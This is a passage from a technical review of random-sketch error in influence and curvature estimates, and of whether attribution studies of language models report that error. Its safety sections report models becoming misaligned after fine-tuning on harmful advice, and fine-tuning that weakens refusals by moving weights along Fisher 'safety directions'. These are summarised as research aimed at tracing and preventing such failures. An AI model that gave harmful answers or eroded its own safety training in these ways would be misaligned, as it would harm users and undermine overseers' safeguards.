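Noise can hide a change this small. We can cancel most of it by splitting one sketch of 2m rows into two halves, rescaling each half, and comparing the full sketch's score with the average of the two half-size scores. The noise cancels because, to first order, it is linear in PᵀP, and the full sketch's PᵀP is the average of the two rescaled halves' PᵀP. The remaining gap is mostly the difference in bias between sketches of m and 2m rows.

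This is close to a method Quenouille proposed in 1949. That method assumes that the bias can be written in powers of one over the sample size, so Epperly doubts that it is useful for randomized low-rank approximations. Projected influence scores fit this assumption better when m is well above the effective dimension, but not when m is below it. With a flat spectrum, no damping and m below half the rank of F, doubling m doubles the self-influence, so the extrapolation fails.

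The other option is to solve the induced-damping equation of LeJeune and colleagues, which needs only one sketch but doesn't cover two-sided projections. Neither check detects errors that stay the same as m grows, such as EK-FAC's structural error or the loss from truncating F at a fixed rank.

### The leave-one-out error estimate

For low-rank approximations, Epperly and Tropp estimate the error from the probes that built the approximation. With a Nyström approximation from s probes, the method has three steps:

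1. Leave out one probe z and rebuild the approximation F̂ from the others.
2. Compute the squared length of (F − F̂)z. This needs no new product with F, because Fz is already available.
3. Repeat for every probe and average the results.

Each probe is independent of the approximation built without it, so averaging the squared errors on the omitted probes gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared Frobenius error with s − 1 probes. That error is usually slightly larger than the error with all s probes. Update formulas avoid rebuilding the approximation for each omitted probe, and without power iteration the extra work is of order s³, regardless of the number of parameters. On a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix built from molecular data, the estimate took less than 1% of the running time. With 25 or more probes, it was more accurate than an estimate that used ten additional matrix-vector products.

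The leave-one-out estimate measures the error in F, so we have to convert it into an error in the inverse. The bound of Frangella and colleagues does this for a damped Nyström approximation, using E, the largest amount by which the approximation underestimates F in any direction. The Frobenius error is never smaller than E, so we can use its estimate in place of E. The resulting limit is approximate because we have only an estimate of the Frobenius error, and it is very loose if the error is spread over many directions.

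### The jackknife

The jackknife, which Tukey introduced in 1958, estimates variance in a similar way. It computes the result s times, leaving out a different probe each time, and adds up the squared deviations from the mean. It does not divide this sum by s − 1, as an ordinary variance estimate would, because its results share almost all their probes and so vary much less than independent results would.

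Epperly and Tropp extend the jackknife to whole matrices and prove that, on average, it overestimates the variance of an estimate made with s − 1 probes. When they used it to check the five leading directions from a randomized SVD, the estimated standard deviation was 2 to 8 times too large, so the jackknife is better as a warning than as a precise error bar.

One experiment used a Nyström approximation to group 9,426 points into four letters. With 50 probes, the grouping always failed and the jackknife estimate was high. The estimate fell as more probes made the grouping succeed. The error in the approximated matrix fell steadily throughout, so it did not indicate when the grouping would start to work.

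A high jackknife estimate can mean that there are too few probes or that the result is very sensitive to small changes in the matrix. More probes may not help in the second case. A low estimate is inconclusive, as Epperly points out, because a result can have low variance but a large bias.

Epperly's version for functions of a Nyström approximation can be adapted to the damped inverse. It requires a function that equals zero at zero. The weight 1/(σ + λ) equals 1/λ there, but subtracting this constant makes it zero without changing the variance. Epperly tested the method on the matrix square root and on leading directions, where it modestly overestimated the standard deviation. Epperly did not test it on the damped inverse.

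For a random projection with independent rows, we can leave out rows of P instead of probes. Let M = PFPᵀ + λI, v = M⁻¹Pg and v' = M⁻¹Pg'. By a standard formula for deleting a row and column from a matrix, leaving out row i lowers the score by

v_i v'_i / (M⁻¹)_ii,

apart from a rescaling that is nearly the same for every row. The sum of the squared deviations of these m numbers from their mean is the jackknife estimate of the score's variance. When m is well above the effective dimension, it agrees on average with the first-order variance formula for a fixed pair.

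The jackknife gives an error bar from a single sketch. After v, v' and the diagonal of M⁻¹ are computed, it takes only about m extra operations per pair. Epperly and Tropp did not test it on projected influence scores. It doesn't apply directly to LoGRA's two-sided projections or to CountSketch, whose rows are not independent.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates error by resampling the sketch. Lopes, Wang and Mahoney (2017), in *A Bootstrap Method for Error Estimation in Randomized Matrix Multiplication*, applied it to sketched matrix products. The same three researchers extended it to regression in *Error Estimation for Randomized Least-Squares Algorithms via the Bootstrap* (2018):

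1. Compress the rows of the dataset to m sketched rows and solve the regression.
2. Draw m of the sketched rows at random, with replacement, and solve it again.
3. Record the distance between the two solutions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take, for example, the 95th percentile of the distances as an error bound.

This needs only the sketched data, and the repeats can run in parallel (Murray, Demmel and colleagues, 2023, *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*).

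The version closest to influence scores is for ridge regression, whose solution is a damped inverse times a vector. Narahara, Kawashima and Kanamori (2026), in *Bootstrap Error Estimation and Sketch-Size Selection for Sketched Ridge Regression*, tested it on four datasets with 10 to 20 coefficients each. With a sketch size 15 times the number of coefficients and 199 resamples, the nominal 95% bound held in 92.0% to 95.3% of trials. A correction for the limited number of resamples, which picks a slightly larger distance as the bound, raised this to 94.7% to 97.7%. They also replace the repeated solves with a faster first-order approximation.

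The method applies most directly when a researcher estimates F from a random sample of training examples, because the bootstrap can resample those examples. But the theory assumes a fixed number of coefficients as the sketch grows. In that limit, the bias shrinks faster than the noise and can be ignored. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than there are sampled examples, so the bias may not be negligible for them.

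The bootstrap fails for some sketches. Epperly and Tropp used it to estimate the standard deviation of the largest singular value from a randomized SVD, and the result was 60,000 times too large, compared with 3.9 times for the jackknife. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct original probes, and the repeated ones add nothing to the approximation, so the bootstrap measures the noise of a much smaller sketch. Undamped influence scores have the same problem when m is below the rank of F, because repeating a row of P does not change the space the rows span. With damping, repeated rows do affect the score, so the bootstrap should work better if m is well above the effective dimension.

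*Error Estimation for Sketched SVD via the Bootstrap* (2020) covers a different sketched SVD. The bootstrap gives more detailed error estimates for it than the jackknife does, but Epperly and Tropp object that this SVD is much less accurate than the standard randomized one.

### Choosing the damping and the sketch size

These error estimates can also guide the choice of sketch size, m. Noise falls roughly as 1/√m, so if a trial with m = 1,000 has an error of 0.10, reducing it to 0.02 should take an m of about 25,000. For a firmer guarantee, Narahara and colleagues compute an error bound at each of several candidate sizes and choose the smallest whose bound meets the target. With five candidates, each bound needs 99% coverage to keep the overall chance of a wrong choice at about 5%.

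But sketch error is a poor guide to the damping, because the damping with the least sketch error need not be the one that best predicts retraining. Hu and colleagues therefore choose the two settings in order:

1. Using a large sketch, compute the LDS on a small validation set for a range of damping values, and choose the λ with the highest LDS.
2. Keep that λ and increase m to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension.

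Setting the sketch size to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension gives 1,000 to 10,000 for an effective dimension of 100. For Llama-1 at a damping of 5, the upper limit of 8,000 on the effective dimension gives a sketch size of 80,000 to 800,000, far above the 4,096 dimensions that attribution methods often use. The range of 10 to 100 comes from three small models, so it may not hold for language models. The first stage also requires retrained models, and the LDS of the final scores should be measured on queries not used to choose λ.

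The second stage requires an estimate of the effective dimension. The projected matrix gives one, m − λ tr(M⁻¹). This estimate can never exceed m, and it is too low when the sketch is small because projection adds damping. If m is 1,000 and the estimate is 900, the sketch is too small, and the true effective dimension could be much higher.

Trace estimation avoids this problem, although each matrix-vector product then requires solving a linear system. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner, 2022) presents a method that lets the user set an error tolerance and a failure probability. The method adds leading directions one at a time, using two products for each, until another direction would save fewer than two products in the random part of the estimate. The proof covers a prototype and does not apply to the practical version, which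 reuses some products, but the practical version's failure rate in tests stayed within the chosen limit. Even an error of 10% in the effective dimension would be small compared with the tenfold range in the second stage.

### Selecting from many candidates

A 95% interval is valid for an example the researcher chose before seeing the scores, but too narrow for one chosen because it ranked near the top of a long list. Among a million training examples with no influence on a query, about 25,000 would have 95% intervals entirely above zero. If the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation, about one of the million would score more than 4.75 standard deviations above zero. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the threshold has to be about 5.3 standard deviations.

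The problem is worse if we estimate each example's noise separately from five sketches. Some examples will have five similar scores by chance, which makes their standard errors far too small. About one in a million examples with no influence would have a mean more than 40 of its own standard errors above zero. Pooling the noise estimate over many similar pairs avoids these extreme values.

Another solution is to make a shortlist with one sketch and score it with fresh sketches. High scores in the first sketch are partly due to chance noise, which the fresh sketches don't share. The researcher can also rescore the shortlist with an iterative solver, which takes one solve per query and removes the projection error but may add minibatch noise.

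The shortlist must be long enough to include the examples that matter. Suppose there are a million candidates, nearly all with no influence, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.56, as in the earlier example. An example with a true score of 5 would have about a 73% chance of ranking in the top 5,000 and a 94% chance of ranking in the top 50,000.

### Reporting the stability of the top k

When a result depends on a ranking, a researcher can report how often each example appears in the top k across independent sketches. With k = 10 and a million candidates, if all the candidates had equal noise and no influence, the expected number of candidates appearing in the top ten in at least two of five sketches would be 0.001. Two appearances are therefore strong evidence that an example differs from the rest, but the difference may only be that the example has a large self-influence, which makes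 its score noisier.

Five sketches are too few to show that an example is almost always in the top ten. If an example appears there in all five, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its true frequency is only 55%. If it appears there in all of 20 sketches, the limit rises to 86%.

These frequencies describe the ranking from a single sketch. A published ranking that averages five sketches will be more stable. To measure its stability directly, the researcher could draw ten sketches, average them in two groups of five, and report how many of the top k items the two lists share. Bias affects both lists in the same way, so even complete agreement does not show that the order is correct.

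### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented. A researcher wants to know which of 100,000 fine-tuning examples led a language model to give a harmful answer. F is the empirical Fisher over all 100,000 examples, and the researcher chose the damping by LDS on a separate set of queries. The sketch size is 8,192, about 20 times the effective dimension of 400. The table shows the three examples with the highest average scores across five independent random-sign projections.

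| Example | Score in each sketch | Mean and 95% interval | Times in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31, 36, 29, 34, 35 | 33.0 ± 3.6 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 14, 9, 12, 17, 8 | 12.0 ± 4.6 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 7, 1, 13, 4, 5 | 6.0 ± 5.6 | 1 of 5 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but they don't correct for the selection from 100,000 candidates. Pooled over many pairs, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.0 for one sketch and 1.34 for the average of five. With this many candidates, limiting the chance of any false positive to 5% requires a threshold of 4.9 standard deviations, which is 6.6 for the five-sketch average. A and B are above the threshold and C is below it.

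To check for bias, the researcher splits each sketch in half. A's average score is 32.2 with half-size sketches and 33.0 with full-size ones, so the remaining bias is about −0.8. This is much smaller than the gap between A and B.

The researcher could report: "Example A had the highest influence score in all five sketches (33.0, 95% interval 29.4 to 36.6). Example B also scored above the threshold for 100,000 candidates, but ranked in the top ten in only three of the five sketches. We could not distinguish example C's score from projection noise. The intervals cover only projection noise. We did not retrain the model without these examples, so we do not know whether removing them would have prevented the harmful answer."

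## Do attribution studies of large models report this error?

Five prominent attribution studies from 2023 and 2024 describe their random steps clearly. Three of them project gradients at random, but none of the error bars they report isolates the effect of the projection. This omission matters a great deal for a claim that one document caused one answer, because the claim rests on a handful of scores. It matters little for an average over thousands of queries, which can be reliable even if many individual scores are not.

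### Five tests of adequate reporting

A study reports its sketch error adequately if it passes five tests:

1. It names every random step and gives its size.
2. It redraws the sketch while keeping everything else fixed.
3. Its interval covers the quantity that the conclusion uses. An interval for the LDS, for example, says nothing about the rank of one document.
4. It checks for sketch bias, by comparing sketch sizes or computing some exact scores.
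5. Its conclusion would still hold if the results moved by the stated error.

Small studies have drawn the random projection more than once. Wojnowicz and colleagues drew two projections for their malware classifier, and Hu and colleagues drew five for each of their small models and compared the results with exact scores.

### The five studies

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to trace the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters to their pretraining text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It examined whether models retrieve the answers to mathematical questions from their training data or learn general procedures.

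The other three use random projection. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGRA, the two-sided projection. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which searched all 365 million passages in a model's training data. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library and uses it to compare attribution methods on small models.

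| Study | Random steps named | What the study repeated | What the repeats measure | Check for bias | Would the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Yes: sampled labels, partial scan of the training text | Validation, with ten sets of test examples | Average agreement with the PBRF | Partial: PBRF on models of up to 810 million parameters | Broad patterns probably; lists of top sequences would change |
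| Ruis and colleagues | Yes: randomized SVD, sampled documents | Fine-tuning of small models, five seeds | Effect of deleting groups of documents | Approximations justified in an appendix | Main contrast probably; one finding may be noise |
| Choe and colleagues | Yes: two-sided projection | Five trained models | LDS on small models | Partial: random and non-random projections compared | Average accuracy yes; single documents untested |
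| Chang and colleagues | Yes: two-sided projection | No redraw | No intervals | Partial: several sketch sizes | Large average differences yes; single documents untested |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes: projection to 512 or 2,048 numbers | Five training seeds; five sets of retraining subsets | LDS in two settings | Two sketch sizes tried, best result kept | Large differences between methods yes |

The dattri benchmark comes closest to separating its sources of randomness. In one analysis, Deng and colleagues trained models with five different seeds and tested the attributions on the same retraining subsets. In another, they kept the training seed fixed and used five different sets of subsets. The error bars were mostly small. Neither analysis varied only the random projection, but a third could do so by keeping the model and the subsets fixed and changing the projection's seed. By the paper's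 timings, 20 runs of TRAK on a single trained ResNet-9 would take about 12 minutes on one GPU.

Grosse and colleagues don't use random gradient projection. To process many queries at once, they apply the inverse curvature to each layer's query gradient, then compress the result into a rank-32 matrix. This compression has no random seed, so repeating it would not show how much error it adds. The appropriate check is to compare the scores with those from uncompressed gradients. They did this on the 52-billion-parameter model and found that the two sets of scores were highly correlated.

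The study by Grosse and colleagues has other sampling error, however. Its EK-FAC curvature estimate depends on sampled text and on labels drawn from the model's predictions. The search for influential sequences is a larger source of variation, because it covered at least 10 million sequences but only a fraction of the training text. If a search covers 5% of the text, a second random search of the same size would miss about 95% of the first one's top sequences. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they show.

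### Sketch size and bias

Studies check for bias less completely than they describe their random steps. Chang and colleagues tested several sketch sizes on models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. At 65,536 dimensions, performance had begun to level off on the two smaller models but was still rising on the largest. They went no higher because the stored gradients already filled 87 terabytes. The main results therefore use a sketch that the paper's own test suggests is too small.

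TrackStar adds no constant damping to its curvature matrix, so the projection supplies some of the damping. A larger sketch would then change the scores on average, as well as make them less noisy.

Choe and colleagues add damping equal to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. If that average refers to the projected matrix, it is about the trace of F divided by m, which is also the most damping that an ordinary random projection can add. The effective damping could therefore be up to 11 times the stated value. The formula behind this limit does not cover two-sided projections like LoGRA's, so the true figure may differ, but the possible bias is large enough to need checking.

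Choe and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that projection can do the same job as damping, by removing directions with small eigenvalues. This argument fits a projection onto the leading eigenvectors, which they tested, but not a random projection, which mixes all directions. The eigenvector version did better on two image datasets but relatively poorly on GPT-2, so they used random projection for the larger language models.

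### Averages over many queries

Chang and colleagues evaluated TrackStar on 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country a college is in. For each prompt, the method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. At least one of the top ten stated the fact for 49.6% of prompts, compared with 41.3% for the best version without TrackStar's task-specific curvature correction. This improvement of 8.3 percentage points is much larger than the standard error from sampling prompts, which is about 0.7 points.

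All the prompts share one projection, so their errors are not completely independent. But to first order, the errors for two prompts are uncorrelated if their gradients are perpendicular after applying the damped inverse. Projection noise therefore mostly cancels across varied prompts, and cancels less across prompts with the same template.

Projection noise tends to lower TrackStar's success rate because it can push a relevant sentence out of the top ten and replace it with an irrelevant one. Noise in scores cancels when the scores are averaged, but averaging success over more prompts would only measure the lowered rate more precisely. BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no gradients, succeeded on 77.3% of prompts, and some of its lead over TrackStar may be due to the projection.

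Chang and colleagues' main conclusion is more secure. They argue that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most influences the model. They tested this by giving the model one extra training step on each retrieved sentence and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's top ten raised that probability by 0.90 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25's and 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. Sketch noise would probably make TrackStar's selections less influential, so it is unlikely to have produced this result.

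Choosing training data also depends on the combined effect of many documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. By that standard, a method can be useful despite considerable noise in individual scores.

### Broad patterns

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. Having 40 questions of each kind gives 95% intervals of roughly 18% to 45% and 0% to 9%, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

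Random error in the scores is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to displace answers to reasoning questions far more often than answers to factual ones. A systematic error could do this, because the method scores only the feed-forward layers and treats the attention layers as fixed, and Ruis and colleagues note that some forms of reasoning may take place in attention.

They also found that documents tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same mathematical type, with p-values below 0.00000004. These p-values treat the 5 million documents as the sample. With that many independent documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would be equally significant. But the conclusion is about types of question, and the study used 20 questions of each type, so an interval should reflect the variation between questions. Control questions that looked similar to the reasoning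 questions but required no reasoning provide better evidence, because most of them showed no such correlation.

A less certain finding is that, for the 35-billion-parameter model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues say this may be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

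Grosse and colleagues had a similar problem with sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant, so the paper generally leaves them out of its examples. They say it is unclear whether these sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. Their broad finding, that larger models draw on text related by theme rather than by shared words, is based on many queries. But they compared EK-FAC with the PBRF only on models of up to 810 million parameters, so EK-FAC's accuracy on the 52-billion-parameter model is less certain.

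Sindlinger and colleagues separately object that the studies by Chang and Ruis don't explicitly verify that high-scoring examples have the property relevant to the model's behaviour, and that an example may score highly because of some other feature that often occurs alongside that property. The first claim seems too strong for factual questions, since both studies checked whether top-ranked text contained the answer. The problem of co-occurring features remains, and an accurate sketch would not resolve it.

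### Claims about particular documents

Choe and colleagues used LoGRA to search a billion tokens of web text for the sources of language-model outputs. When Llama-3 wrote about a product for manipulating dreams, the top document was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Other results were harder to explain. When Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, listed the pros and cons of household robots, the top document was about a criminal sentencing in Illinois.

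They suggest three possible reasons for such failures:

- The model's output is too incoherent for its gradient to carry useful information.
- The billion tokens contain nothing more relevant.
- The document influences the output through features that people can't easily recognise.

Projection noise is a fourth possibility. They could have tested it by rescoring the top documents with a new projection. The first explanation has some support, since failures were more common with Pythia than with better models that used the same projection size. The third is hard to test by reading documents, because it allows any document to be relevant.

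Chang and colleagues report similar cases. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics. They suspect that long or repetitive passages get high scores because the gradient sums contributions from every token. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It uses per-token scores to explain why redundancy and distractors reduce performance, and it improves attribution by combining only the highest token scores.

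Projection noise could also put an irrelevant passage first, but a rough calculation suggests this could happen only if no relevant passage scored much above 0.023. TrackStar's scores are cosines between vectors of 65,536 numbers. If the vectors of unrelated passages point in random directions, their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. Among 365 million such passages, the highest score would typically be about 0.023.

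Two-sided projection can be considerably noisier, however. Suppose two single-token gradients have identical activations and perpendicular output gradients, so their exact dot product is zero. Projecting each side to 64 numbers, which gives 4,096 numbers in total, produces an error of about 12.7% of the product of the gradients' lengths. An ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers produces an error of 1.6%. The two-sided error is larger because only the 64 numbers on the output side can distinguish the gradients. Longer passages and multiple layers reduce this error, but we would need to redraw the projection to measure by how much.

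### What retraining tests cover

These studies don't redraw their projections, which is reasonable because tests against retraining already include sketch error. Choe and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples, retrained small models and measured how the models' outputs changed. In this test, LoGRA did slightly worse than EK-FAC but clearly better than the other methods. This is direct evidence that its rankings are useful despite projection noise.

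Repeating a sketch over a full corpus can also take a lot of storage and compute. Storing five projections for TrackStar would take about 435 terabytes, and computing them separately would mean processing 160 billion tokens five times.

But retraining tests support only the settings they cover. Choe and colleagues used 128 numbers per side in their retraining tests and 64 per side for the billion-parameter models, which they did not retrain. The sketch they used to search for the sources of Llama-3's outputs was therefore a quarter the size of the one they had tested, and the model was much larger. Results from small models may also fail to carry over in other ways. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data.

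A good average result also doesn't limit the error in any single attribution. In one test by Ruis and colleagues, deleting the 50 highest-ranked documents from GPT-2's fine-tuning data raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 22.49, compared with 22.09 after deleting 50 random documents (each figure had an uncertainty of 0.02). The ranking clearly found influential documents, but the same result could occur even if half of the 50 had no effect.

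Computing requirements are a weaker objection for smaller searches. Processing Choe and colleagues' billion tokens again would take about 59 hours on one GPU at the speed they report for Llama-3, and cost roughly $240 at the price they give. For TrackStar, a researcher could redraw the projection for the top-ranked passages and a random sample of the rest, which would show how much noise the lower-ranked passages have. A sample of 100,000 passages would need only about 26 gigabytes per projection.

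To check a claim about a particular document, a researcher could also use the extra-training-step test from Chang and colleagues, which involves no projection. They report averages over the top ten passages and all prompts, but the test gives a result for each passage. It measures how one more training step on that passage changes the finished model, so it doesn't show what the passage did during the original training.

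## Do safety claims based on curvature or attribution report it?

Safety studies that use curvature or attribution mostly give no error interval for the scores themselves. This often does not undermine the conclusion, because the researchers removed data or edited weights based on the scores and measured the result. Noise usually makes such a test less likely to succeed, so a clear success is good evidence even if the scores are noisy. Precision matters much more when a conclusion rests on the scores alone or on a null result.

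### Tracing misaligned behaviour to training data

A language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad career advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad advice and scored each piece both with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores curvature. For the cosine similarity, they first randomly projected each module's gradient to 256 numbers.

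They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 training runs for each condition. After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. With 440 answers from each of 12 models, sampling the answers gives each rate a standard error of at most 0.7 points, and variation between training runs adds to this.

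Sketch noise can't explain this result. If the scores had been pure noise, removing the top-scoring fifth of examples would have had the same effect as removing a random fifth. The conclusion is also about groups of more than a thousand examples rather than the exact rank of any one.

Paulo and colleagues also conclude that the most influential examples differ between models. This claim is more sensitive to noise, because noise lowers the correlation between any two sets of scores. As a baseline, they report a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and some were negative on the other datasets. If all the models' scores are about equally noisy, dividing by 0.8 corrects for the noise and gives roughly 0.4 to 0.75, so noise doesn't account for the differences between models.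 Retraining also supports this conclusion, since OLMo's own scores generally worked better than other models' scores for filtering OLMo's data.

The baseline shows how far to trust individual examples, though it does not isolate how much of the noise comes from the projection. The paper lists the ten most influential pieces of career advice. If the scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 between seeds, only about three of those ten would reappear with another seed.

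Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss gradient with the gradient of an internal activation along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". They build their EK-FAC curvature from 5,000 training examples, with a damping of 0.001, and give no interval for the scores. The main evidence again comes from retraining, where removing the highest-scoring examples from four datasets that mixed harmful and harmless examples substantially reduced the trait.

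In one comparison in the paper, for a single answer about revenge, the top group of training examples under concept influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions. This ratio is not evidence that either method is more accurate, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in loss. In a more informative follow-up test, removing whole groups of examples and retraining had a stronger effect when concept influence chose the groups.

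### Detecting memorized data

Curvature can also describe how the loss on an image bends as its pixels change, with the parameters held fixed. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, use this input curvature to find images that a classifier has memorized. For each image, they estimate the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian H by averaging ‖Hz‖² over ten random-sign probes z, then average the estimates over training epochs.

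They give no interval, but the probe noise is probably small. With ten probes, the relative error is at most about 45%, and the CIFAR-100 scores are averaged over 300 epochs. If each epoch used fresh probes and the curvature changed little between epochs, averaging would reduce the error to at most about 2.6%. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) also uses ten probes and reports that its results were robust with 5 or 20.

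Garg and colleagues checked the curvature scores against memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang obtained by training thousands of models on different subsets of the data. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because curvature scores are never negative and memorization scores rarely are. For example, two unrelated sets of exponentially distributed scores would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A rank correlation would have been a better test.

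The other checks are more convincing. With 1% of CIFAR-100 deliberately mislabelled, a random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random untouched one 91% of the time. Of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature, 45 belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. Readers can confirm this second finding by looking at the images and their labels, so it needs no error bar.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that each memorized example creates sharp curvature in its own direction in parameter space, but that this sharpness mostly disappears when curvature is averaged over the dataset. Directions that many examples share stay sharp, so the flattest directions in the average should contribute most to recitation.

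To test this, they estimated K-FAC curvature from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flatter directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the edited matrices. The table shows how often each model still recited a memorized passage exactly. The SVD edit keeps the leading singular directions of the weights without using curvature, and BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove.

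| Edit | 7B model, training text | 7B model, historical quotes | 1B model, historical quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 27.7% |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 39.6% |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 57.0% |

The paper gives no intervals for the curvature or for these percentages. Merullo and colleagues warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, but the edit removes the corresponding directions regardless of the exact eigenvalues. The large fall in recitation is therefore strong evidence that the removed directions were involved.

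The result is weaker evidence that curvature is needed to find the flat directions. On the 7B model, K-FAC and SVD differ by 1.4 points on 512 quotes, with a standard error of about 2.3 points from sampling the quotes. The 12-point difference on the 1B model is much too large to be sampling noise. The edit also reduced arithmetic accuracy to 66–74% of its original level, so the flat directions do more than store memorized text.

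Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied input curvature to image generators. The average curvature of validation images diverged from that of training images around when the models began to copy their training data. Averaging over many images makes this result fairly robust to probe noise. But an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it, and the main text gives no interval for either quantity.

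### Certifying that data has been removed

Approximately removing someone's data from a trained model is not enough to delete it. Suppose only one training example uses a particular feature. If the deletion leaves even a tiny non-zero weight on that feature, anyone who sees that weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, therefore define a certificate. It compares the edited model with a model trained without the example. For any set of possible models, the probabilities that the two procedures produce a model in that set may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. The method has three steps:

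1. During training, add a random linear term to the loss.
2. To delete an example, add H⁻¹Δ to the parameters. Here Δ is the example's loss gradient, including its share of the L2 penalty, and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining data.
3. Bound the length of the total gradient at the new parameters. This gradient would be zero if the step had reached the new minimum exactly.

The certificate is valid only if the random term is large enough to hide the remaining gradient. Guo and colleagues use the exact Hessian of a linear model, so there is no sketch error. For logistic regression with inputs of norm at most one, they prove that the norm of the remaining gradient is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty and plays the same role as damping.

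A sketch would add a second error. If v is the sketched step, the remaining gradient is

(H' − H)v + (Hv − Δ),

where H' is the average Hessian along the step. The first term is the error that exists even with an exact inverse. The second comes from the sketch. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the exact method's bound is 0.01. If Δ has length one and the sketched step leaves 10% of it uncancelled, the second term is 0.1. The random term would have to be about 11 times as large to hide both errors.

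A certificate is still possible with a sketch, because one exact product with H measures the second term for any given deletion. The certificate requires an upper limit, so a typical error or a 95% interval is not enough. With one of the noise settings that the theorem allows, δ is about 0.0005. A bound that fails 5% of the time would raise the total failure probability to about 0.05, a hundred times higher. The worst-case error also grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

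Later work disputes how far the original result extends. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that a single Newton step is not enough when a model has many parameters relative to the data. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the inverse Hessian can be arbitrarily large when the loss is not convex, and uses a locally convex approximation to obtain a bound. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) leaves a certified guarantee to future work. Without that guarantee, tests on the edited model can show that the method works in the cases tested, but they can't certify removal.

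### Locating safety-related weights

Researchers also use curvature to find the weights that keep a model safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates a block-wise empirical Fisher from harmful prompts paired with refusals, and takes its leading eigenvectors as the safety-relevant directions. By its account, refusals weaken when later fine-tuning moves the parameters along these directions, and how much they weaken depends on how sharply the loss curves along them. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), another Fisher-guided method, likewise assumes that some weights matter much more to safety than others.

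*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows theoretically that if fine-tuning has to keep the parameters close to those of the safety-trained model, the sensitivity of the loss around that model controls the trade-off between safety and capability. A theorem about exact curvature needs no error bar, but using it to predict whether a particular model's safety training will last requires a sufficiently accurate estimate of the curvature.

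Using the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher may matter more here than sketch noise. If the model can only refuse or comply, a prompt it refuses with probability 0.90 contributes a hundred times as much to the empirical Fisher as a similar prompt it refuses with probability 0.99, but only about nine times as much to the true Fisher. The leading "safety directions" could therefore mostly reflect the few prompts on which the model is least reliable.

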